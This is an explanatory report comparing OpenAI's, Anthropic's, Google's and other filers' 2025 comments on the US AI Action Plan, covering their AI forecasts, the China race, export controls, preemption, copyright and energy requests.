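# AI companies' US policy filings since 2025: forecasts of powerful AI, the race with China, and what was asked of government

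## How the White House came to ask AI companies for advice in 2025

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies in the United States try to influence federal policy as energy and drug companies do, by meeting officials, testifying before Congress and sending written comments when the government invites them. In February 2025 the new administration of President Donald Trump invited comments for its AI Action Plan, the statement of federal AI policy that the White House published on July 23. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google all replied. Several companies combined predictions of very powerful AI with requests on energy, building permits, chip exports and state law, and presented both as part of a race with China. People still disagree about whether the companies believed those predictions or made them to get what they asked for.

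### The order and the request for information

Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Biden's order, issued in October 2023, had among other things required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days after revoking it, Trump issued his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence."

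The one-sentence policy section of the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to write a plan to achieve this. He also told them to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

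The administration had already set its aim when it asked for advice, and only the means were open. On February 6, the National Science Foundation issued the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), with comments due by March 15. A request for information (RFI) is a notice in which a US agency invites public comment before it writes a policy. When an agency writes binding regulations, it has to answer the significant points that commenters raise, but here officials promised only to take the comments into consideration.

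Officials asked for concrete proposals on about twenty topics, including chips, data centers, energy, cybersecurity, regulation, intellectual property, government purchasing and export controls. The list did not include how capable AI would become or when, but respondents could add topics, so companies were free to offer forecasts.

The administration also made clear which arguments it would welcome. Lynne Parker, OSTP's principal deputy director, introduced the request as a first step toward "securing and advancing American AI dominance." The White House's announcement, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), included a promise to keep burdensome requirements away from private companies. Even so, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) collected comments from groups that wanted whistleblower protections, federal oversight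 of how developers design advanced AI, and "red lines" against systems that violate civil rights.

### What a filing was, and how many people sent one

Anyone could respond to the request by email or post. Each person or institution could send one response of up to 15 pages, which had to name the filer and include a statement approving it for public release. The statement also allowed the government to reuse the text in the plan "without attribution." Officials did not require an oath, and they noted that a response was not an offer that could become a contract. A company that responded was therefore not swearing to its forecasts or binding itself to act on them.

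Companies could file under the organization's name alone, and large companies usually leave such papers to their policy staff and lawyers, so a filing does not show which researchers or executives, if any, endorsed a given prediction. Officials could also copy a sentence without crediting its source, which makes it difficult to trace what any one company contributed to the finished plan.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Federal Register website showed more than 8,700 comments as of March 18, none of them public yet because officials still had to review them. The law firm Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the exact figure. The total had grown by the time OSTP released the collection, which is dated April 24 by NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing research across agencies and ran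 the request. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) gives a rounded total, and NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025) puts it at 10,068.

The official count after review was 10,068, about 1,300 more than the running tally of 8,755 from the first days after the deadline. The review does not explain the increase, because NITRD removed duplicates and off-topic submissions, which can only have lowered the number. The most likely explanation is that staff had not yet logged all the emails and letters in mid-March, although NITRD did not give a reason. The White House also described the comment period as seven weeks, which is correct only if counted from the executive order. Respondents had a little over five weeks from the notice.

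Companies were a small minority of those who commented. According to an IAPP analysis published after the Action Plan came out, more than 9,000 comments came from private individuals, nearly all of them worried that AI developers were training models on copyrighted work. About 755 came from companies, trade groups, nonprofits, state and local governments and academics. Although most of the comments were about copyright, the plan does not mention it.

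### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, began work in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. On January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, it upset the new administration's assumptions by releasing R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. R1 had abilities similar to those of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download and run it.

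By January 27, a week later, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That day, shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, fell almost 17%. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, put the loss in Nvidia's market value at nearly $600 billion. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, put it at slightly more than that.

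The low reported cost of DeepSeek's models was one source of alarm. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) put the cost of training R1 at less than $6 million. That figure is actually for V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek got $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, which leaves out the research, the failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers. Even so, *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) compared the $5.6 million with an estimate of about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. The contrast was awkward for American companies because it raised the question of why they needed to spend so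 much if a small company could come close to the best models for so little. Days before the alarm, Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, largely for OpenAI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that cheaper training leads companies to spend more, because they put the savings into smarter models. This answer suited Anthropic, which buys many chips, but CSIS's analysts agreed that American developers had behaved this way for years. They thought the fall in cost followed the existing trend, and were surprised instead that a Chinese laboratory had found some of the new methods.

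The second worry concerned export controls, the US limits on selling advanced technology abroad. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. In October 2022 the US government had banned sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which exchanged data more slowly but had the same processing power as the banned chip. Officials closed the gap in October 2023, but by then Chinese buyers had a large stock. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that the restrictions had pushed Chinese researchers to become more efficient. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied that whatever a laboratory can do with few chips, it can do better with more. CSIS's account of the loophole favors Brundage's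 side, since DeepSeek's chips were close to the best available and its results are therefore weak evidence of how a laboratory fares under controls that work.

Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries," though he also said that cheaper models were a good thing. David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said R1 showed that the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to drop Biden's rules. Congress was more alarmed. On April 16, a House committee on China published its findings on DeepSeek (Mintz, 2025), and Gizmodo quoted the committee as calling DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security.

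Trump signed the order for the Action Plan four days before the market fell, and its text mentions neither China nor DeepSeek, so it would be wrong to conclude that DeepSeek prompted the plan. R1 did change the circumstances in which companies drafted their comments. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, found concern about China's progress in nearly every submission it reviewed, and OpenAI cited DeepSeek by name.

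### Export controls, the diffusion rule and preemption

Under US export controls, an American company that wants to sell a listed product to a listed country or buyer must apply for a license from the Commerce Department, which can refuse. Since 2018, successive administrations have used these controls to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the second Trump administration as having both tightened and loosened them.

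A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule to stop China from obtaining chips or computing power through third countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers: the United States and 18 partner countries could buy without a license; most others needed a license and faced a cap on total computing power; and officials would presume refusal for China, Russia and North Korea. It also covered the weights of advanced models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, so they could use the comment period to argue for changes before they had to follow the rule. Commerce later announced that it would not enforce the rule.

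Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can use it to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules, but the White House cannot do so by publishing a plan, because a plan has no legal force. Preemption was a pressing subject in 2025 because Congress had passed no general AI law and state legislators had introduced nearly 800 AI bills by March. Not all of those bills would have placed duties on private companies, so the total can overstate the burden on them.

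### The forecasts, and how to judge them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and OpenAI used the term in its filing without defining it. Anthropic prefers "powerful AI," meaning systems that match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. That standard is still loose, but an observer could at least tell when a system plainly failed to meet it.

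Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. It ranges from a model writing code that an engineer checks to full automation, in which a system would choose the question, run the experiment and decide what to try next.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Automated research makes this loop possible, but it may not speed up, because experiments also need chips and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A forecast of recursive self-improvement gives a government much more reason to hurry than a forecast of AGI, because it predicts how fast AI will advance after AGI, not just what AI will be able to do.

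OpenAI and Anthropic forecast AGI or powerful AI in their March 2025 filings, but neither wrote there that AI would automate AI research. That argument appears in essays, testimony and later papers. To judge whether the companies forecast AI that speeds its own progress mainly to win favors, an outsider would therefore have to look beyond the filings.

The companies may have made their claims mainly to win government favor. They may instead have believed the forecasts and based their requests on them. A third possibility is that they chose their wording to suit the government they were addressing, whatever they believed.

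A 15-page comment cannot show by itself whether a company believed its forecast, because a sincere company and a calculating one might file the same text. Comparing the comment with the company's other statements and actions gives better evidence. Positioning is a weaker explanation if the company made the same forecast years earlier, or to people who could grant it nothing. The case for sincerity is stronger if the company spent its own money as though the forecast were true, or asked for rules that would put it at a disadvantage. Whether the company tailored its wording to its audience is harder to test, since both sincere and calculating companies might do so. One test is whether it described the same expected technology differently to the White House, to investors and to the public.

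## What the March 2025 filings forecast and what they requested

Anthropic sent its comment on March 6, 2025. OpenAI and Google dated theirs March 13, two days before the deadline. The three companies asked for much of the same help with electricity and federal contracts, but their predictions differed considerably. Anthropic defined powerful AI and predicted when it would arrive. OpenAI did neither, though it told officials in its first paragraph that AGI was approaching. Google mentioned AGI once, near the end.

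### OpenAI

Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the company's 15-page comment. After quoting the policy sentence from Trump's executive order, OpenAI (2025) says in one sentence that the American AI industry "approaches" AGI while the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030." That sentence gives a year for China's goal but no date or definition for AGI, so its AGI forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong.

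OpenAI did explain why it expected fast progress, in three "scaling principles." One is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up requires multiplying those resources by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. On its own, this would be a reason to stop spending at some point, but OpenAI also claimed that the social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases linearly. If both claims hold, a model's value eventually outgrows any fixed power of its cost, and investing more remains worthwhile.

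The two claims do not have equal support. OpenAI described scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources put into it, as precise over many orders of magnitude. It introduced the claim about value with "We believe" and gave no measurements, although the case for spending depends on that claim.

Another principle, OpenAI wrote, is that the cost of using a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Its example was the price per token (a word or a piece of one, the unit in which developers charge), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold yearly fall would have lowered the price only roughly 20- to 30-fold over that period.

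OpenAI also claimed that the calendar time needed to improve a model "keeps decreasing." As evidence, it cited benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare computers with people. Computers once took about 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark, then five years, and by 2025 one to two. OpenAI saw no reason for this trend to stop in the near future. But these figures don't directly measure how quickly developers can improve a model, because the time computers take to beat people at a benchmark also depends on how hard its designers made it.

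China takes up more of the argument in OpenAI's filing than AGI does. OpenAI thought DeepSeek's R1 was at best on par with several American models, but treated it as a sign that the American lead was "not wide" and was narrowing. It listed four advantages it believed China had. One was an authoritarian state's ability to gather data, energy, engineers and money quickly. Another was the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure finance abroad, which could push borrowing countries toward Chinese AI. The other two were American state laws and the copyright rules of democratic countries, which it said constrained American developers far more than Chinese ones. Later in the filing, OpenAI asked for changes to both sets of rules.

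The first request was relief from state law. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures that year. It proposed a voluntary partnership, run by the Commerce Department, in which companies would tell the government about risks and new capabilities and let it test their models. In return they would get classified information on threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of the most capable ("frontier") models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

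Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that most leading developers, including OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration this kind of testing voluntarily. OpenAI's side of the bargain was therefore something it had already agreed to do. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

On exports, OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of the diffusion rule and move many more countries into the top one. Any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and presented little risk of passing chips to China could qualify. Tier II would shrink to countries with a record of letting chips leak, and the caps on each country's computing power would be removed. Using terms from sales planning, OpenAI called the whole world except China and its few allies the "total addressable market"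 and the countries that preferred to build on American technology the "serviceable addressable market." It took a stricter line on China, proposing coordinated bans on Huawei's chips. It also suggested extending the existing controls to chips used for large-scale inference (running a model after training it).

OpenAI's copyright request concerned fair use, the American doctrine that lets people use protected works without permission for certain purposes. OpenAI argued that training a model transforms the works it learns from and does not replace them in the market. It also warned that the race with China would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies lost fair use. Its requests were milder than this warning. It asked the government to resist foreign copyright rules, check whether American companies had enough data, release more government data,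 and intervene in lawsuits and policy debates where fair use was at risk.

The longest list of requests concerned infrastructure. OpenAI endorsed several ideas that it credited to the administration, including a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), government commitments to buy computing power, government guarantees, tax credits and loans. Its own proposals included a National Transmission Highway Act to expand power lines, fiber and gas pipelines, on the scale of the 1956 act behind the interstate highways. It asked for AI Economic Zones where officials would issue permits faster, with possible exclusions from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of what they approve. It also wanted the government to speed up orders for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, which allows it to move an order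 to the front of a manufacturer's queue.

One item in this list would have put a burden on AI companies themselves, as OpenAI suggested requiring them to supply "meaningful amounts" of computing power to public universities. It did not specify an amount.

Finally, OpenAI wanted to sell to the government more quickly. It wrote that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial world. It proposed a faster route for vendors that met certain criteria, including having their own model in the top 20 on a recognized evaluation. OpenAI would easily meet that criterion, but a software firm that resells another company's model would not. OpenAI also asked the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for which it saw no commercial market.

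### Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and defined the term specifically enough for officials to check the prediction. Such a system would have Nobel-level ability and be able to work independently for long periods, use every interface available to a person working at a computer, and control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools through digital connections. Anthropic suggested imagining "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

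That wording is hedged, since "could" and "as soon as" describe the early end of a range. Elsewhere in the same ten-page filing, Anthropic wrote without hedging that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration," which means before January 2029. The two statements are compatible if the first gives the earliest likely date and the second gives the latest. But Anthropic gave no probability for either, and an official who read only the introduction and conclusion would have seen only the unhedged statement.

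Anthropic gave few reasons for the date. It cited "current research trajectories" and referred readers to Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. It was more specific about danger, reporting that in its own tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released ten days before the filing, had become noticeably better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. Exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes supported the finding. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. It said R1 did not have dangerous capabilities but was a warning about later models.

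Anthropic also projected that by 2027, training a single leading model would take linked computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027, enough for ten such training runs at once. It noted that developers would also need a great deal of power to run models for customers, but it did not show how it had arrived at the figure. To reach the target, it wanted faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines, the use of federal land, and possibly existing federal funds. It warned that without enough power, American developers might move abroad, perhaps to authoritarian countries already offering cheap energy, where their models could be stolen.

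Anthropic asked for tighter export controls, while OpenAI asked for more open trade. Under the diffusion rule, a buyer in a Tier 2 country could order fewer than 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and those orders did not count toward the country's cap. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this and asked for a lower threshold, though it left the number to the government. It also asked the government to require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips, and to increase funding for the Commerce Department's enforcement staff.

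The most consequential export request concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2024 for sale to China. The H20 is worse than the H100 at the initial training of a model, and the controls did not cover it. Anthropic argued that the H20 was nonetheless very good at generating text, and that this had become important to training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well, so a developer needs chips that generate attempts quickly. If Anthropic was right, the controls restricted chips suited to the older way of improving models but not chips suited to the newer one, which is used to train reasoning models such as R1.

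Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to evaluate AI models itself. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department office that tests models, to develop national security evaluations, and to secure classified computing facilities to run them on. This would give the government the capacity to gather evidence about the models' risks. If evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, Anthropic wrote, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them.

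Anthropic's section on laboratory security followed from the controls on chips, because a foreign government that stole a finished model would not need the restricted chips to train it. One theft could therefore undo much of what the controls achieved. The company proposed channels for sharing intelligence between laboratories and spy agencies, faster security clearances, new federal standards for protecting computing clusters, and a study of the security that "highly agentic" models, which carry out long tasks on their own, might need.

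Anthropic's remaining requests covered the government's own use of AI and AI's effects on the economy. Anthropic wanted the administration to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and to add AI to it, which would make the government a very large customer for companies like Anthropic. It also asked for new questions about AI in two Census Bureau surveys and for a study of how AI might change what the government can tax. It did not ask for preemption or mention any request on copyright, the two subjects on which OpenAI and Google agreed most closely.

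### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions AGI once, on the tenth of twelve pages. Google cites "progress toward" AGI as a reason for the federal government to identify dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models and to work with industry on common safeguards. It does not define AGI or say when it might arrive.

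Google's case relied mainly on predictions about computing. It wrote that the computing needed to train models had historically doubled every six months, and that the computing needed to run them would grow by orders of magnitude. It cited an industry projection that power demand from AI data centers would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's target for the United States alone was larger. Google called the shortage of new energy the core near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. It asked for reform of permits and transmission, better grid planning, and public support to reduce the risk of investing in new generation.

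Google objected most strongly of the three to the diffusion rule, saying it imposed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. It proposed no replacement but promised a detailed analysis by the rule's May deadline. Like OpenAI, it asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. It also wanted a national privacy law because differing state rules affected its use of data. Google defended fair use and similar copyright exceptions for AI training. It argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models, and opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets.

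Several of Google's requests had little to do with frontier AI. It wanted to keep a procedure that lets companies challenge patents that the patent office granted by mistake. This was the only subject on which it named China, whose share of American patents was growing. It also asked for rules against anticompetitive software licensing and bundling in government contracts. Google would probably have raised these ordinary business disputes in any comment on federal technology policy.

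Meta gave its filing to the technology newsletter Platformer before the government published the full set. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, most of the filing defends models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. Meta argued that these models were essential to beating China and that restricting their export would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the standard for the world. It also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, a more direct request than OpenAI's. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* adds that Meta urged federal agencies to use open models and warned about the cost of differing state rules.

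Microsoft, by the same account, emphasized its spending of more than $50 billion on American AI infrastructure in 2025. It asked for a modern electric grid, permits for data centers, domestic production of grid equipment, access to publicly funded data for AI training, and national programs to teach AI skills. It also supported laws against deepfake fraud. Meyer reported that Microsoft also wanted more countries in Tier 1 of the diffusion rule, but he took this from a blog post by its president, Brad Smith, because the company had not yet published its comment.

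Neither Platformer nor PYMNTS reported that Meta or Microsoft forecast AGI or claimed that AI would automate AI research. The filings themselves would be stronger evidence, since both outlets were summarizing policy requests and could have left out a sentence about the future. But PYMNTS did mention Anthropic's forecast, and would have had the same reason to mention another equally striking one.

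The companies also avoided the vocabulary of AI safety. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris the month before that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and both OpenAI and Google approvingly quoted other lines from that speech. Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic, reported that the word "safety" occurs once each in OpenAI's and Google's filings and nowhere in Meta's. OpenAI's filing actually uses it three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice about standards bodies and foreign regulators, but none of these uses refers to a danger from OpenAI's own models.

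### Filers who made no AGI forecast

The Edison Electric Institute (2025), the association of American investor-owned electric companies, asked for much of the same energy support, but it forecast electricity demand rather than AI capabilities. It cited an estimate that data centers could consume up to 9.1 percent of US generation by 2030, compared with about 4 percent at the time, and noted that grid planners had nearly doubled their five-year forecasts of demand growth, from 2.6 to 4.7 percent. Demand had barely grown for almost two decades before that.

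The association used these figures to argue for grants, loan guarantees and tax credits for generation and transmission, faster connection of new power plants that serve data centers, and federal support for nuclear power. It adopted the administration's phrase "AI dominance" and presented the utilities as partners in achieving it. Its members stood to gain as directly as the AI companies did. They planned to invest more than $200 billion that year and wanted data centers to connect through the existing grid and pay for the services they used.

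The overlap with OpenAI is close enough to show that a lobby could argue for public money and faster construction from utility forecasts alone. It does not show that OpenAI's forecast was insincere, because a company that really expected AGI would also need power lines. A forecast of AGI could add scale and urgency to the argument. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts within about two years, and a 2030 projection like those the utilities cited would not justify that speed.

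Some filers that did not forecast powerful AI also asked for relief from regulation. The letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, began with the growth in small businesses' use of generative AI, which had almost doubled in a year to 40 percent, and an estimate that AI could add 10 to 20 percent to economic growth over a decade. It then quoted Vance on the danger of overregulation. PYMNTS reported that the ride-hailing company Uber and the bank JPMorgan Chase wanted federal law to override state AI rules. Neither develops frontier models, and a business that operates in many states has an obvious reason to prefer one set of rules however AI develops.

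The table sets the AI companies beside the utilities.

| Filer | Forecast | Reason given | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI is approaching, with no date or definition | China means to lead by 2030 and the American lead is narrowing; models improve faster and cost less to use | Preemption in return for voluntary cooperation; more Tier I countries and no country caps; fair use; purchase commitments, guarantees and tax credits; a transmission act; environmental-review exclusions; faster procurement |
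| Anthropic | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027; five gigawatts to train one model by 2027 | Models will soon matter greatly to security and the economy; rivals could smuggle chips or steal models | 50 gigawatts by 2027; faster permits; controls on the H20; a lower 1,700-chip threshold; government testing; laboratory security; economic monitoring |
| Google | "Progress toward" AGI, undated; rapidly growing need for computing | Energy is the main constraint; conflicting rules slow innovation | Permit and transmission reform; a lighter diffusion rule; preemption; fair use; limits on developers' liability |
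| Meta | None in the accounts of Platformer and PYMNTS | Open models are essential to beating China | No export controls on open models; fair use by executive order; federal use of open models |
| Microsoft | None in the account of PYMNTS | The United States must stay at the forefront | Grid modernization; data center permits; public data for training; AI skills programs |
| Edison Electric Institute | Data centers use up to 9.1 percent of US generation by 2030; nothing on AI's abilities | Electricity demand is rising after two flat decades | Grants, loan guarantees and tax credits; faster grid connection; nuclear power |

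### No company predicted automated AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each came near the idea that AI will do AI research, and none of them stated it.

OpenAI came nearest to forecasting recursive self-improvement when it claimed that the time needed to improve a model keeps falling, though it did not say why. AI systems that write code and run experiments could be one cause, but larger budgets, more chips and more engineers would produce the same trend. OpenAI also predicted that AGI would create a "flywheel," in which greater freedom leads to more productivity and prosperity and then to further innovation. This loop resembles recursive self-improvement, but its innovation comes from people across the whole economy, and OpenAI did not name AI models among the things that improve.

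Anthropic's case is more curious because its definition of powerful AI nearly implies the claim. The system it described would match Nobel Prize winners in computer science, mathematics and engineering and work alone for weeks. Such a system could presumably do a good deal of AI research, but Anthropic did not say so. When it described the consequences of powerful AI, it wrote about weapons, cyberattacks, jobs, tax revenue and government services. Even its proposed study of highly agentic models was about keeping them secure and under control.

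Google devoted a section of its comment to accelerating AI research and development, but did not predict that AI would do some of the work. It proposed faster public funding, computing power, good datasets and partnerships with the national laboratories. Google described AI as a tool for discovery in physics, biology and other sciences, but did not extend this idea to computer science. Its blog post announcing the comment called AI "a breakthrough in how we make breakthroughs."

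Lack of space is an unlikely explanation for the omission, since Anthropic used ten of the 15 pages allowed and Google used twelve. The omission also does not show that the companies doubted that very capable AI would speed up later progress. They may have thought the idea too speculative for a policy comment, or feared that officials would see it as a reason for regulation. The filings are not enough to tell which. An official who knew only these documents would have learned that very capable AI might arrive soon, but would have had no reason to expect progress to speed up further once it did.

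### Which requests depended on the forecast

Most of Anthropic's requests depend on its forecast, so an official who rejected the forecast could reasonably reject them too. If AI had stopped improving in March 2025, the government would have little need to build a permanent staff for testing dangerous capabilities, and less reason to use census surveys to look for a large economic shift. The five-gigawatt cluster would never be built, and the 50-gigawatt target would lose its basis.

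Most of OpenAI's requests do not depend on its forecast of AGI. Even if that forecast were wrong, security approval for federal software would still take more than a year, transmission lines would still take a decade, and authors would still object to companies training models on their books. OpenAI's comment reflects this, using the term AGI only in the first three pages, which make its general argument, and in none of the five sections of detailed proposals. Anthropic, by contrast, used the term "powerful AI" in its requests on testing, export controls and laboratory security.

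OpenAI's scaling principles complicate the case for some of the help it requested. If each further step in intelligence is worth so much more than the last, private investors should be eager to fund it, and OpenAI itself wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars around the world were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure. Government guarantees and tax credits therefore need another justification, and OpenAI gave two. It argued that newcomers struggle to raise the capital to compete with companies that already own vast data centers, and that investors who can't find American projects will put their money into Chinese ones. The first is a reason to help companies like OpenAI compete with larger American rivals, while the second depends on the race with China.

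OpenAI's copyright request depends more completely on the race with China. Without China, OpenAI could still have argued that training is a transformative use, but that is a question for the courts, and the answer doesn't depend on whether AGI is near. The national security claim made copyright a matter for the White House, but OpenAI did not estimate how much worse a model would be if its developer had to license the disputed works or do without them. Platformer called it absurd to suggest that the United States would immediately lose to China if its companies had to pay for data. A defender of OpenAI could answer that small differences in quality might matter in a close contest, but would still need evidence of how large the difference is.

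OpenAI's case for preemption was also about China. It said China benefited when American states passed laws that were easier to enforce against domestic companies. Google also asked for preemption, but argued that conflicting state laws would slow development and that frontier AI should be a federal responsibility. It did not mention China in that argument. So not every company's request for preemption depended on the race with China, and none depended on a forecast of AGI.

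A forecast of powerful AI could have supported federal preemption of state law. If models will soon be able to help people make weapons, it makes sense for the federal government, which has access to classified information, to set the rules instead of fifty states. OpenAI hinted at this when it proposed that a single federal office coordinate expertise on national security. But that argument supports replacing state rules with binding federal ones, and OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership. A voluntary partnership is harder to defend the nearer and more dangerous the technology is. Anthropic, which made the most definite forecast, asked the government to prepare for mandatory testing and did not ask it to preempt state law.

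The case for chip controls depends on both the forecast of powerful AI and the race with China, because the controls give up sales in order to slow a rival in a technology expected to matter a great deal. Anthropic argued that tighter controls would let the United States keep "a durable lead," but did not explain why the lead would last. Chips improve, Chinese manufacturers learn, and in most technologies an advantage of a year or two eventually disappears. Google wrote of a "durable competitive advantage" and OpenAI of locking in American competitiveness, also without explaining what would stop China from catching up later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered an answer in a January 2025 essay, and it depends on AI that helps build its successors.

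## The argument that a lead in automated AI research would last

The argument is that AI could be an exception to the usual pattern, in which competitors eventually catch up. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, the country that has them first can use them to develop the next generation, which can then do the research faster. A rival that still relied on human researchers would fall further behind even as it improved. Many more officials might give up billions of dollars in chip sales for a permanent lead than for a six-month one.

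The best-known early versions of this argument came from outside the companies' policy offices. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, so a lead of months might prove decisive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country expecting its rival's lead to become permanent would have a reason to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Among the companies that advised the White House, only Anthropic clearly tied the argument to a policy request, which was for limits on chips.

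### Amodei's essay on chip controls

Dario Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in late January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1 and about five weeks before Anthropic sent its filing. Many people were asking whether a cheap and capable Chinese model had shown that export controls did not work. Amodei argued that R1 made the controls more important.

He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that several American companies would definitely have that many chips, so the outcome depended on whether China would too. If it did, both sides would have powerful AI, in what he called a "bipolar" world. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar," at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies having it.

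Amodei wrote that it was unclear whether the unipolar world would last, but that there was "at least the possibility" that, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." He was much more definite about policy, calling well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips, and therefore the most important factor in which of the two worlds came about.

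Amodei also gave a reason for withholding chips from China that does not depend on the lasting-lead argument. He did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced, because China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI, and its large industrial base might then carry it into a commanding lead. This would justify withholding chips even if AI never helped to build better AI, though a lasting lead would raise the stakes.

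404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* described Amodei's essay as an ultimatum, a choice between domination by an American AI and domination by a Chinese one. Amodei had tried to soften this in a footnote, writing that everyone should benefit from AI in science and medicine and that the aim was to prevent military dominance by authoritarian states. The footnote doesn't fully answer the objection, because the same chips can train models for medicine and for weapons.

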